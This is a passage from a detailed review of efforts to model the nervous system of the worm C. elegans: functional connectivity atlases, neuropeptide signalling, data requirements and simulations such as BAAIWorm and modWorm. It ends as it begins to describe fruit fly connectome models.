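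It is hard to infer whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory because one neuron can affect another in more than one way. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but it also releases neuropeptides, and its overall effect on AIY is excitatory.

### Signals that bypass the synapses

Neurons store neuropeptides in dense-core vesicles, small packets that release their contents into the fluid around the cell. This release requires a protein called UNC-31, but ordinary synaptic vesicles can release their contents without it. Removing UNC-31 should therefore weaken extrasynaptic signalling and leave most synaptic signalling intact.

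Randi and colleagues deleted most of the *unc-31* gene in the TWISP strain and repeated the experiment in 18 of these mutants. Many functional connections remained, but a smaller proportion of neuron pairs were connected than in worms with the gene. The mutants' responses also agreed better with the wiring model, though still poorly. This is what one would expect if some of the signals missing from the model are extrasynaptic.

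The clearest case is RID, a neuron with few and weak outgoing synapses. Activating RID produced strong responses in the neurons URX, ADL and AWB in worms with the gene, but weak or no responses in the mutants. RID has no synapse on any of the three. The shortest routes to them take two or three steps, and each relies on a single synaptic contact that appears in only one of the four connectomes. All three neurons make receptors for peptides that RID produces.

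To look for other cases, Randi and colleagues searched for pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in worms with the gene but functionally non-connected in the mutants. They found 53, including AVDL and AVDR, left and right counterparts with almost no wiring between them. Signals in these pairs were about as fast as in other pairs, and some took less than a second. The peptides here seem to act much like ordinary transmitters, whereas biologists had mostly thought of peptides as slow signals that adjust how easily a neuron responds.

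The true number of extrasynaptic connections is probably higher than 53, because a pair that communicates through both peptides and synapses would still respond in the mutants, and the search would miss it. The connections on the list are best treated as candidates, because the mutation also blocks the release of chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin from dense-core vesicles, and worms that have lacked the protein all their lives may differ from normal worms in other ways.

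Two other projects of 2023 mapped where peptide signals could travel. Beets and colleagues screened the worm's neuropeptides against its receptors and found 461 matching pairs. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, combined such matches with data on which neurons express which genes. If one neuron makes a peptide and another makes a receptor for it, the first may be able to signal to the second. On average, the worm's neurons have more of these potential connections than synaptic ones. William Schafer, who worked on the map, told Drug Target Review's *Discovering the principles of nervous system function* that the network is also much less centralised than the wiring.

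Like the synaptic map, the peptide map shows which connections are possible but not how strong or fast they are, or when they are in use. It is also so dense that many pairs of neurons picked at random would probably have a suitable peptide and receptor. Most of the 53 candidate pairs do, but this is weak evidence on its own. The case for RID is stronger because the response disappeared in the mutants.

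### Running the measured responses as a model

The atlas can also serve as a model. For each trial in which the target and another neuron both responded, Randi and colleagues fitted a kernel, a function that converts the activity of the first into that of the second:

ΔFᵢ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ kᵢⱼ(s) ΔFⱼ(t − s) ds

Here ΔFⱼ is the change in brightness of the activated neuron j, ΔFᵢ is the change in neuron i, and kᵢⱼ(s) is the influence on neuron i of what neuron j was doing s seconds earlier. A simple kernel is

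k(s) = cγe^(−γs)

where c sets the sign and strength of the effect and γ sets its speed. If neuron j suddenly brightens by 1 and stays there, neuron i changes by c(1 − e^(−γt)). With c = 0.5 and γ = 1 per second, the change is 0.32 after one second and levels off at 0.5. The fitted kernels combine several such exponentials, so that a response can start late or level off early.

To run the model, a user chooses a neuron and gives it a pattern of activity. The program then calculates the other neurons' responses by applying the average kernel for each functional connection. All the numbers come from measurements, so nobody has to guess the connections' strengths, signs or timing.

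Randi and colleagues tested the kernels by using them to predict which neurons would be active together in separate worms, which they recorded without activating any neurons. These predictions were better than those from synapse counts or from the wiring model. They were best when only six neurons drove the simulated activity, but Randi and colleagues chose those six because they gave the best match, so the improvement from using them may be somewhat overstated.

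The kernels have two limitations as a basis for emulation. First, the laser activated only one neuron at a time, so the experiment did not show how a neuron responds when two others are active together. Their combined effect is often not the sum of their separate effects. Second, each kernel combines all the routes between two neurons. If neuron A affects neuron C only through neuron B, silencing B in a worm would stop the signal. A would still affect C in the kernel model, because the kernel from A to C doesn't depend on B. The model therefore fails a basic test of emulation, which is to respond to interference as the animal does. A model would need to include the direct connections between neurons to pass this test.

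### The case for the wiring diagram

Cornelia Bargmann, who defended the connectome in the 2012 debate, wrote with Eve Marder a year later that a wiring diagram alone could not give "the dynamics of even two neurons". Biologists still use the worm's wiring diagram to generate hypotheses. In *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, Emmons (2024) divided the neurons in the updated diagram into ten groups that correspond to broad categories of behaviour, and used the diagram to suggest what some unstudied neurons do.

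Stronger evidence for the diagram came from Leifer's own laboratory. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (2024), Matthew Creamer, Leifer and Jonathan Pillow used the wiring only as a list of permitted connections and let the atlas data determine the strengths. Their model has the general form

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + noise

where x is the activity of all the neurons and u is the stimulation. The matrix A holds the strength of each direct connection, and an entry can differ from zero only if the connectome has a synapse there. A signal can still reach a neuron without a direct connection, because it can take one step through A at each moment.

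Creamer and colleagues fitted the model to some worms and used it to predict responses in others. The predictions matched the measured responses 92 percent as well as repeated measurements matched each other. Shuffling the wiring while keeping the same number of connections made the predictions much worse. Allowing the model to use connections that are not in the wiring diagram did not improve its predictions. The Transmitter quotes Leifer as concluding that "most signaling is happening along the wires".

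This result and the 2023 one need not conflict, because they use different standards. The earlier comparison scored the model against perfect agreement, which no model can reach if the worms differ among themselves. The 92 percent measures how close the model comes to the limit set by those differences. For example, if the average responses of two groups of worms had a correlation of 0.6, a model at 92 percent of that would reach about 0.55. A large part of what happens in any one worm could remain unexplained.

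The shuffling test is good evidence that the pattern of connections matters, but the evidence against a large role for peptides is weaker. Many neurons without a direct synapse are only two or three steps apart in the wiring, so a model with adjustable connection strengths may reproduce a peptide signal by sending it through synapses instead. Creamer told The Transmitter that extrasynaptic signals may be very important for particular connections even if they are a small part of the total, and that differences between worms may have hidden some of them. Leifer's group plans to measure the peptides directly with optical sensors.

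Without fitted strengths, the wiring is a poor guide even to the overall organisation of signalling. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, used the same algorithm to group the head neurons first by their synapses and then by their measured responses, which produced 20 groups and six groups respectively. The agreement between the two groupings was 0.105, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no more overlap than chance. The main exception was the pharynx, whose neurons formed a separate group both times and have only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. Only two neurons, AVEL and AVER, which help the worm move backward, were among the most highly connected in both networks.

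Other experiments suggest that hubs in the wiring do matter. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites recordings in which these hubs were strongly associated with brain-wide patterns of activity, and in which silencing several of them disrupted those patterns. It still calls the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour unresolved.

### Differences between worms

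The atlas and the models fitted to it describe an average worm. In 2011 Varshney and colleagues described the connections as largely the same from one animal to the next, while a more recent estimate is that 40 to 50 percent of connections can differ between two worms. These descriptions may be compatible, because the size of the difference depends heavily on whether one counts connections or synapses. For example, two worms might share 60 connections of ten synapses each, while each also has 40 single-synapse connections that the other lacks. Then 40 percent of each worm's connections would be missing in the other, but only 40 of its 640 synapses, or about 6 percent. The fragile routes from RID are real examples of such weak connections.

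This may explain part of the mismatch between wiring and responses. When comparing direct connections, Randi and colleagues counted two neurons as wired if they shared at least one synapse in any of the four connectomes, so some of the wired pairs that did not respond may have had no synapse in the worms they recorded.

Responses also varied when Randi and colleagues activated the same neuron repeatedly. Another neuron might respond in one trial but not the next, or its response might differ in strength, time course or even sign. Part of the variation comes from how strongly the laser activated the target, but the kernels, which correct for this, also varied. The worm's internal state is another likely cause, since Atanas and colleagues found neurons whose relation to behaviour changed with the animal's state. Averaging over worms and states hides these differences, and the work on crab neurons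 showed that a model built from averages may not behave like any of the individuals.

### Where worms store what they learn

Learning is a harder problem, because a complete model would have to include the process that changes its own parameters. Worms can learn about temperatures, smells and tastes, but biologists do not fully know where any of these memories is stored. Learning might change the strength of synapses, the sensory neurons or the gap junctions. A 2021 study of how worms navigate towards or away from salt found evidence for changes in the sensory neurons, and a 2019 study found that gap junctions can also change. A worm that learns a temperature might store it in the sensitivity of its temperature-sensing neuron, without changing any synapse.

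If so, even a perfect measurement of all the synapses would miss the memory. Measuring responses could detect it, but only if experimenters also test the senses and compare trained with untrained worms. The atlas used a laser instead of natural stimuli, and all its worms were untrained. Some of the variation between the worms may well come from differences in experience, but the data cannot separate that from differences in wiring or internal state.

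### Proposals to measure every neuron

Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, propose to collect the missing data on a much larger scale. The 37 authors include Edward Boyden, whose laboratory hosted the summer interns who had looked into uploading worms. The group wants to find the input-output function of every neuron and muscle cell, a rule for calculating the cell's activity from the recent activity of all the cells that affect it, including through peptides. Combining these functions and connecting them to a simulated body should reproduce the worm's behaviour.

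Haspel and colleagues propose the following procedure to collect the data that OpenWorm lacked:

1. Breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of making an actuator, so that a different random set of neurons responds to light in each animal.
2. Use tiny fluid channels to place ten paralysed worms side by side under a fast microscope.
3. Illuminate all ten with ordinary light, and record calcium throughout their bodies about ten times a second.
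4. Identify the neurons by their NeuroPAL colours.
5. Pool the data and fit a machine-learning model to them.

The random actuators remove the need for a two-photon laser. The average worm would have actuators in two of its 300 neurons. About 14 percent of worms would have none and could serve as controls, while about 72 percent would have them in one to three neurons, though Haspel and colleagues estimate about 80 percent. They expect one setup to test 50,000 worms a year and consider this enough to activate every pair of neurons. Both neurons in a given pair would have actuators in one worm out of 22,500, or about two worms a year. One setup would therefore need about four and a half years to test an average of ten worms per pair, and in many of those worms a third neuron would also respond to the light.

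Haspel and colleagues also estimated how much recording the fitting would require. If a neuron's function has K parameters, and one parameter takes 10 seconds of recording, then

time = c² × K × 10 seconds

The factor c reflects how hard it is to tell the inputs apart. If two neurons are always active together, passive recording cannot show which of them drives a third. Activating neurons at random breaks up such correlations and lowers c to between 1 and 3. Haspel and colleagues used the worst case, c = 3, and estimated K at 10,000, which gives 900,000 seconds. That is 250 hours, not the 250 days stated in the paper, or 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms.

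K is by far the least certain number. If each neuron only added up its inputs, about 30 parameters would be enough. Haspel and colleagues think the figure is probably between 1,000 and 100,000, which would mean 25 to 2,500 hours. The 10 seconds per parameter may also be too low, because it assumes about 100 useful observations in that time, and calcium signals change so slowly that successive images largely repeat one another. The calculation also assumes recordings of the entire nervous system, and nobody has yet made one that distinguishes every neuron.

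The finished model should move, feed, defecate and lay eggs, and a male version should mate. Haspel and colleagues would compare perhaps a thousand slightly different virtual worms with a group of real ones, so that natural variation would not count as an error. They leave out learning because it takes longer than the few minutes of a typical recording. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, the result would therefore be closer to a functional emulation than to a species-generic one.

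In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025), Boyden and Konrad Körding, his co-author on the 2023 proposal, point out that the existing data on the worm's genes, wiring and activity come from different individuals. They propose to activate and record neurons in a living worm, then preserve it and map its wiring and molecules with expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that a light microscope can show finer detail. With data from enough worms, researchers might learn to predict what a neuron does from the molecules it contains. They could test a model built this way by removing the same ion channel from the model and from a real worm and comparing the effects.

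If that worked, the method would be useful for large brains, where nobody can activate every neuron one by one but preserved tissue is easier to map. It could also supply the paired data needed for Kaufman's test with trained worms. But nobody can yet reliably predict a neuron's function from its molecules.

### How many experiments it would take

A simple calculation shows why experimenters cannot just try everything. Suppose a worm has 300 neurons, each trial takes 30 seconds, and each combination needs ten trials:

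| Neurons activated together | Combinations | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 300 | 25 hours |
| Two | 44,850 | About 3,740 hours, or 156 days |
| Three | 4,455,100 | About 42 years |

Even the 25 hours in the table's first row is optimistic. Recordings of the 113 worms in the atlas total up to 75 hours, three times as long, and a third of the neuron pairs in the head are still missing. The laser's targets were chosen mostly at random, some targets did not respond, and some neurons were too dim to find or name.

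The table also assumes a single strength of stimulation and a single internal state. Testing each pair with two strengths per neuron would take four times as long, and repeating those tests in hungry, well-fed and sleeping worms would triple that, turning the 156 days into about five years. Several microscopes could share the work on pairs, but larger combinations would soon become too numerous to test.

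Experimenters therefore have to choose which trials to run, preferably by using a model to pick the trial expected to improve it most, as Dalrymple proposed in 2011. They could start by activating every neuron alone and then test only those pairs that affect a common target. In the atlas, each activated neuron has about eight functional connections on average. If these were spread at random over the head, a little over a quarter of pairs would share a target, and testing only those would take about 1,060 hours instead of 3,740. But this rule would never test two neurons that are each too weak to produce a visible response in a third but strong enough together. An adaptive experiment would need to include some pairs that the model predicts will be uninteresting, to find out where the model is wrong.

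Neither proposal names a funder or gives a budget. The funded work is the narrower research at Princeton. *Network architecture of neural signaling in C. elegans*, by Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, lists the US National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation, the Simons Foundation and the Boehringer Ingelheim Fonds as supporters of the comparison of wiring and signalling. Leifer presented the results in a 2026 talk, *How a neural network's signaling relates to its structure*, and credited the Keck and Simons foundations. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* argues that start-ups, or focused research organisations set up to deliver a particular tool or dataset, may suit projects on the scale of the two proposals better than university laboratories do. That would address Dalrymple's point about academic careers, but someone would still have to pay for several years of experiments.

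## Models of the worm, 2018 to 2026

Until someone carries out these experiments, modellers have to work with existing data. OpenWorm filled the gaps in that data mostly with assumptions. Since 2018 modellers have tried two main ways of replacing those assumptions. Some build detailed model neurons and adjust the connections until the network's activity resembles a real worm's. Others leave out the anatomy and train an artificial neural network to predict recorded activity. Leading examples of both appeared in 2024.

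### BAAIWorm

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024, joins a detailed neural model to a soft body in a simulated fluid. It divides each neuron into compartments less than 2 micrometres long.

In a model of this kind, the membrane equation for compartment k has the standard form

C dVₖ/dt = −Σᵢ gᵢ mᵢ hᵢ (Vₖ − Eᵢ) + Σₙ Gₖₙ (Vₙ − Vₖ) + Iₖ

The first sum adds up the currents through the different types of ion channel. For type i, gᵢ is the conductance when every channel is open, and Eᵢ is the voltage towards which the current pulls the compartment. The gates mᵢ and hᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and together set the fraction of channels that conduct. The second sum is the current that flows along the fibre from neighbouring compartments, and Iₖ is the input from synapses, gap junctions or an electrode. The gates follow the voltage with a delay:

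dmᵢ/dt = (m∞(Vₖ) − mᵢ) / τᵢ

Here m∞ is the value the gate would settle at if the voltage stayed constant, and τᵢ sets how quickly it reaches it. The same kind of equation holds for hᵢ.

A neuron with two compartments shows what compartments add to a model. Each compartment has a leak of conductance G and a resting voltage of −60 millivolts, and a conductance of G joins the two. A synapse of conductance G pulls the first compartment towards 0 millivolts. The first compartment settles at −36 millivolts and the second at −48. A point neuron with the same total leak and the same synapse would settle at −40. If the neuron's outgoing synapses are in the second compartment, the point model overestimates the signal that reaches them.

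This detail requires extra measurements, and few exist. BAAIWorm has 14 types of ion channel. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zhao and colleagues checked five representative neurons against patch-clamp recordings, in which a glass electrode sealed to the membrane measures a cell's electrical behaviour. The five included sensory neurons, interneurons and motor neurons. The team assigned values to the other neurons by functional grouping, which assumes that neurons with similar jobs have similar electrical properties.

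The survey puts the network at 136 neurons, about 45 percent of the worm's total. *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, from the team's own institution, the National Biomedical Imaging Center, describes a simulation of all 302 neurons. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because the survey also lists expansion to the complete nervous system as future work.

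Zhao and colleagues used an optimisation program that repeatedly adjusted the connection strengths, delays and other values to bring the network's activity closer to measurements from real worms. The program did not have to keep each synapse consistent with the transmitter that the sending neuron is known to release.

To test the model, they compared the correlation between the activity of each pair of neurons, on a scale from −1 to 1, with the correlation found by calcium imaging. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28, the square root of that figure. Whether that is good depends on the size of the real correlations. If they were typically about 0.3 in either direction, a model that predicted 0 for every pair would have a mean squared error of about 0.09, only slightly worse. As with the lobster circuits, many different sets of connection strengths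 could probably match the recordings about equally well.

The body consists of 3,341 tetrahedra, small four-sided blocks that can deform, and 96 muscles in four rows of 24. To save computing time, the program does not simulate the surrounding fluid in full. It calculates only the thrust and drag on the body's surface, which lets the body run in real time at 30 frames a second. The simulation works as a loop:

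1. The concentration of food at the worm's position stimulates its sensory neurons.
2. The activity spreads through the network to the motor neurons.
3. The muscles contract, and the body pushes against the fluid.
4. The worm moves, which changes the concentration it senses.

Zhao and colleagues reported that the simulated worm approached the food in a zigzag, as real worms do. They also found that removing the model's neurites (the fibres that extend from the cell bodies), synapses or gap junctions disrupted activity across the network and impaired forward movement. These tests show that the model's behaviour depends on its biological parts, but deleting all the synapses would disable almost any network. Silencing one neuron and comparing the effect with that in a real worm would be a stronger test.

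The zigzag may be hard to reproduce. *Frontier Approaches to Whole Brain Emulation (WBE)* describes an attempt in July and August 2025 by a team that chose BAAIWorm because it seemed the most biologically faithful model published. They needed about a month to get the public code running. The simulated worm's measured distance from the food then consistently diverged from the expected behaviour. The team suspected the part of the program that calculates the food gradient, and discussed the results with one of BAAIWorm's authors. The fault could lie in their setup or in the released code, so the attempt does not show that the original result was wrong. However, the central behavioural claim still lacks independent confirmation.

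Even if the zigzag result is sound, it covers only one behaviour. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of a sensorimotor circuit, which is more accurate than calling it a whole worm. It lacks more than half of the worm's neurons, as well as neuropeptides and learning. The 2025 survey found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides.

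### Predicting activity from recordings

Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*, pooled eight public sets of calcium recordings from 284 worms and used no wiring diagram, ion channels or body. Some worms were crawling, others were immobilised or asleep, and some were being stimulated with light. Each worm had 23 to 179 labelled neurons, and the combined recordings included 247 of the 302 neurons at least once.

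Simeon and colleagues rescaled each neuron's signal, smoothed it and converted it to one value every 0.67 seconds. They then trained artificial networks to predict the next value of each labelled neuron from the values of all the labelled neurons. They used the first half of every recording for training and the second half for testing.

The next value is easy to predict roughly because calcium signals change slowly and smoothing carries part of each value into the next. Simeon and colleagues therefore compared the networks with a simple rule that copies the present value. Copying had a mean squared error of 0.03541, and a linear model did barely better at 0.03533. The more complex networks included transformers, the type used in large language models, and recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from step to step. Only the recurrent networks beat copying.

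A model that can predict only one step ahead is of little use for emulation. To predict further ahead, Simeon and colleagues gave a network 180 steps (two minutes) of real activity, then fed each prediction back in as the next input. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says these predictions were accurate for about 20 to 30 steps, or roughly 13 to 20 seconds. Simeon and colleagues concluded that their networks fell short of predicting or generating activity over long periods.

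Such a network is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms. Its internal units do not correspond to worm neurons, nor its weights to synapses. An experimenter could hold one neuron's input at zero, but could not remove a particular synapse and see what changed.

### How much more data would it take?

Simeon and colleagues also trained networks on different amounts of data. For the type that improved fastest, a continuous-time recurrent network, the error followed

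error ∝ D^(−0.65)

where D is the amount of training data. Doubling D divides the error by 2^0.65 ≈ 1.57. From this the 2025 survey estimated that extending useful prediction from 20 steps to the full 180 would take about 30 times as much data, or recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

The calculation works if the length of useful prediction is inversely proportional to the error. Predicting nine times as far then requires an error nine times smaller, and the data must grow by a factor of

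9^(1/0.65) ≈ 29

The answer is very sensitive to this reasoning, as the following variations show:

| Assumption | Growth in data | Worms needed |
|---|---|---|
| Survey's estimate | About 30 times | About 8,400 |
| Present limit is 30 steps instead of 20 | About 16 times | About 4,500 |
| Error falls more slowly, with an exponent of −0.40, as in the worst type of network | About 240 times | About 69,000 |
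| Length of prediction depends on the typical error, which is the square root of the mean squared error | About 860 times | About 245,000 |

All four rows assume that reducing the error extends the prediction proportionally. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so the same reduction extends it by much less. If errors doubled every five steps, a ninefold reduction would add only about 16 steps, for a total of 36.

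The trend may also fail to continue. If it held from one worm to 284, the error would have fallen about 39-fold. Since most types of network were still no better than copying the present value, much of the improvement may have come from learning that the next value resembles the present one. Further progress requires learning how neurons affect one another, and the error could fall at a different rate as networks learn this.

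Simeon and colleagues always tested the networks on the second halves of recordings from all 284 worms. When they added worms to the training data, they used the first halves of those same recordings. Some of the gain from adding worms could therefore come from learning about the individual animals in the test. Adding worms beyond the original 284 would not bring that advantage.

Some neural activity cannot be predicted from past activity, however much data there is. The pool includes 103 worms from the Princeton experiments, in which a laser activated a neuron every 30 seconds, but the networks received no information about the laser. A two-minute prediction for one of these worms would span about four activations. Natural changes in smell or temperature cause the same difficulty unless the model receives them as inputs.

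If the estimate of 8,400 worms were right, collecting the data would be practical, because one of the setups that Haspel and colleagues propose would test several times that many in a year. Pooling data is also becoming easier. Simeon, Kashyap and colleagues (2024) put the worm's recordings and wiring data into common formats in *Homogenized C. elegans Neural Activity and Connectivity Data*. *POCO* (2025) includes recordings from two worm laboratories in a benchmark that also covers fish and mice, so researchers can test the same forecasting methods on all three animals.

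### The two strategies on the emulation scales

The table compares both models with the requirements for a minimal brain emulation.

| Scale | Minimal requirement | BAAIWorm | Simeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Accurate connectome | Partly met: mapped connections, fitted strengths | Not met: no connectome |
| Extent | Approximately all neurons | Not met: 136 | Not met: 247 in the pooled data, at most 179 in one worm |
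| Cell types | Diversity of types | Met, though most electrical properties come from grouping | Not met: no biological types |
| Neuron model | At least point neurons | Exceeded: compartments | Not met: artificial units |
| Timing | Timescale of spikes | Met | Not met: one value every 0.67 seconds |

BAAIWorm comes much closer to an emulation on these scales, but the scales measure what a model contains, not whether its values are right. Simeon and colleagues' networks have almost no biological detail, but anyone can check their predictions against new recordings. The linear model of Creamer, Leifer and Pillow lies between the two, with mapped connections and fitted strengths.

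### The full connectome without fitting

*Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (Kim, Florman and colleagues, 2025) introduced modWorm, a framework that lets users replace one part of the model, such as the muscles or the synapses, without rebuilding the rest. Its basic version includes 279 neurons with graded potentials, many more neurons than BAAIWorm, but describes each one more simply. It also includes the muscles and a two-dimensional body that bends like an elastic rod. The body's shape affects the neurons, which OpenWorm's one-way connection did not allow.

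In the basic version, Kim and colleagues set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, with one overall constant for each kind of connection. They did not fit individual neurons or synapses to any behaviour, so success is more informative than in the 2005 Hiroshima model, whose weights were fitted to the behaviour.

In one test, the researchers pushed the simulated body with a travelling wave of force, calculated the neural activity that such movements would cause, and ran that activity forward through the simulated nervous system to produce new postures. With the force alone, the postures differed from those of real worms by about 20 percent. With the nervous system included, and the wave repeating about every two seconds, the error fell to 4.6 percent for forward movement and 3.6 percent for backward movement, within the range of variation in real worms. The nervous system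 therefore improved the movement and worked best at a particular rhythm, but the researchers had supplied the wave.

In other tests, Kim and colleagues injected steady currents into neurons that biologists had linked to movement. The model crawled forward or backward, and a second stimulus during movement could make it turn or avoid something. They also deleted neurons from the model and reproduced effects that biologists had seen after killing touch-circuit neurons in living worms. This comparison is closer to the right test for an emulation than BAAIWorm's deletions, although the agreement was mainly qualitative.

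The model's weak point is the labeling of synapses as excitatory or inhibitory. The basic version treats every glutamate synapse as excitatory, although glutamate can inhibit some worm neurons, as it probably does between AFD and AIY. Users can change these settings, but Kim and colleagues counted more than 50,000 possible versions across 13 features of the model, which is too many to test individually.

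### Smaller models driven by recordings

Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, modelled only 15 neurons, most of which help to decide whether the worm moves forward or backward. Another 112 neurons supply input, but the program does not simulate them. It plays back their activity from recordings of real worms. Each of the 15 follows the equation

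τ dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(xᵢ) + β Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ σ(xⱼ)

where xᵢ is the neuron's calcium signal. The function fᵢ gives the neuron two stable levels of activity, one low and one high. The second term is the effect of gap junctions, whose relative strengths W come from the connectome. The third is the effect of synapses, with σ(x) equal to x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so a neuron with below-average activity sends no synaptic signal. The connectome determines which values of A can differ from zero. Morrison and Young estimated the rest by regression on 22 of the recordings from Atanas and colleagues, then averaged the results.

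The model switched between forward and backward states at times similar to those in the recordings. The forward neurons were active together, as were the reversal neurons, and the two groups tended to alternate. The model gives biologists estimates of which inputs promote each direction. But it was compared with recordings from the same collection used to fit it. The input neurons also cannot react to the 15 modeled neurons, so if someone silenced a reversal neuron in the model, the 112 input neurons would continue exactly as they had in the living worm. The model leaves out PVC and DVA, two types of neuron strongly associated with movement, because the recordings did not include them.

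*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) presents a model that predicts the shape of a worm's moving body from neural recordings, including recordings left out of its training data. It can also predict neural activity from body shape. To simplify the problem, the model treats neurons as independent once the worm's behaviour is known. This works well for decoding movement, but the model does not describe how neurons affect one another.

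### Does the worm's wiring compute better than random wiring?

*Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) tests the worm's wiring on its own. In reservoir computing, a fixed network with many loops transforms an input, and training changes only a small output stage that reads the network's activity. Some of the fixed networks used the worm's connections at different ages, and others of the same size used randomised connections. The random networks often did better than the worm's on the chosen tasks.

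In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Creamer and colleagues predicted signals in real worms, and their predictions became much worse when they shuffled the wiring. The reservoir networks performed benchmark tasks that no worm evolved to do, so the two findings need not conflict. The reservoir results also depended heavily on how the network was set up and which version of the connectome it used. These results are a reason not to treat good performance on an artificial task as evidence that a model works like a worm.

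### A faster worm on Loihi 2

*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (Rosen, Gaurav and Yi, October 2026) reports running a 302-neuron worm model on one of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. Loihi 2 is a neuromorphic chip, meaning its circuits process spikes and keep each neuron's state close to where the computation happens. NeuroML2Loihi translates models written in NeuroML, the language OpenWorm uses, into a form the chip can run.

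Rosen and colleagues started from a simple c302 model with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and no muscles. They stimulated PLML and PLMR, the touch neurons in the tail, for 300 milliseconds of simulated time and compared the chip with a conventional simulator running on a low-power Nvidia computer.

| Measure | Loihi 2 | Conventional simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Time to run 300 milliseconds | 0.026 seconds | 31.2 seconds |
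| Energy | 0.013 joules | 28.5 joules |
| Neurons whose voltage changed | 18 | 13 |
| Neurons that spiked | 2 | 2 |

The chip was about 1,200 times faster, but the model was no more faithful to biology. The connection weights were still anatomical counts. Only the two stimulated neurons spiked, and the voltage of the other 284 neurons on the chip did not change. The voltages agreed only moderately with those of the conventional version (correlation 0.43), which is itself a set of untested assumptions about the worm.

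Speed could still help indirectly by making it much easier to search for parameters or test thousands of virtual perturbations. Excluding setup time, one chip could complete more than 3 million such runs a day, compared with about 2,800 for the conventional simulator. But researchers would still need measurements to distinguish good parameter sets from bad ones.

### Adding neuropeptides

OpenWorm's *DD006* (February 2026), a design document, proposes to fill one of the largest biological gaps by adding 31,479 possible neuropeptide interactions from the map by Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues. Only about 5 percent of them overlap with the synaptic wiring. In an unusually good test, developers would run the model with and without the peptides and compare the difference with the one Randi and colleagues measured between normal worms and *unc-31* mutants. A correlation above 0.3, a modest target,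 would count as a success.

The document's status is still "proposed". The design treats peptides as a slow layer that changes states such as arousal, on top of fast signals through synapses. That probably suits many peptides, but some of the candidate peptide signals in the Princeton data took less than a second, and a slow layer would leave out these fast signals. The developers would still have to find strengths and speeds for thousands of interactions that nobody has measured individually.

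## Models of the fruit fly brain built from its wiring, 2023 to 2026

Models built from the fruit fly's wiring have correctly predicted what many individual neurons do. They have done so even though an adult fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as a worm's whole nervous system, and nobody has stimulated them one by one as the Princeton group did in the worm's head. The best-known of these models makes assumptions as crude as those that failed in the worm. It assumes that every neuron has the same electrical properties and that the strength of a connection depends only on its number of synapses.

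### Making a fly connectome

A fly's wiring diagram still comes from electron microscope pictures of dead tissue, but software now does most of the tracing that White and Southgate did with coloured pens. The usual steps are:

1. Technicians stain the brain with heavy metals, which make the cell membranes visible to an electron microscope.
2. They cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one. Some projects instead photograph the surface of a block, shave off a thin layer with an ion beam and repeat.
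3. Software aligns the pictures and traces each neuron through them.
4. People proofread the result, joining fragments of the same neuron and separating neurons that the software merged by mistake.
5. Other software finds the synapses and predicts, from their appearance, which transmitter each neuron releases.

The fifth step gives modellers a probable sign for every connection, which the worm's 1986 diagram did not.

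| Map | Published | Neurons | Parts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larva | 2023 | 3,016 | Brain |
| Adult female | 2024 | 139,255 | Brain, including the optic lobes behind the eyes |
| Adult male | Preprint 2025, journal 2026 | 166,691 | Brain, optic lobes and ventral nerve cord |

Michael Winding and colleagues published the larval map. The adult female map comes from FlyWire, a project in which scientists and experienced proofreaders have corrected the software's tracing since 2019. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the male map in *Cell* on 3 September 2026, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), sorts the male map's neurons into 11,691 types.

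Proofreading takes most of the human effort. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, puts the proofreading for the first version of FlyWire at 33 person-years. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* gives the equivalent of 44 years of labour for the male fly. At 2,000 working hours a year, both figures come to about half an hour per neuron. The worm's wiring diagram took 15 years for 302 neurons, or about 100 hours per neuron even if only one person worked on it.

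The FlyWire map ends at the neck, so it cuts off the neurons that carry commands to the legs and wings. The male map also covers the nerve cord, so a modeller can follow a signal from the senses to the muscles of the body. Enthusiasts soon connected the male map to video games. A second map of a brain and nerve cord, called BANC, comes from a female.

### One neuron, copied 127,400 times

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier release of FlyWire into a working network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. For each neuron i, the model tracks a voltage v and a synaptic input g, both in millivolts:

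T dvᵢ/dt = −(vᵢ − E) + gᵢ

τ dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ

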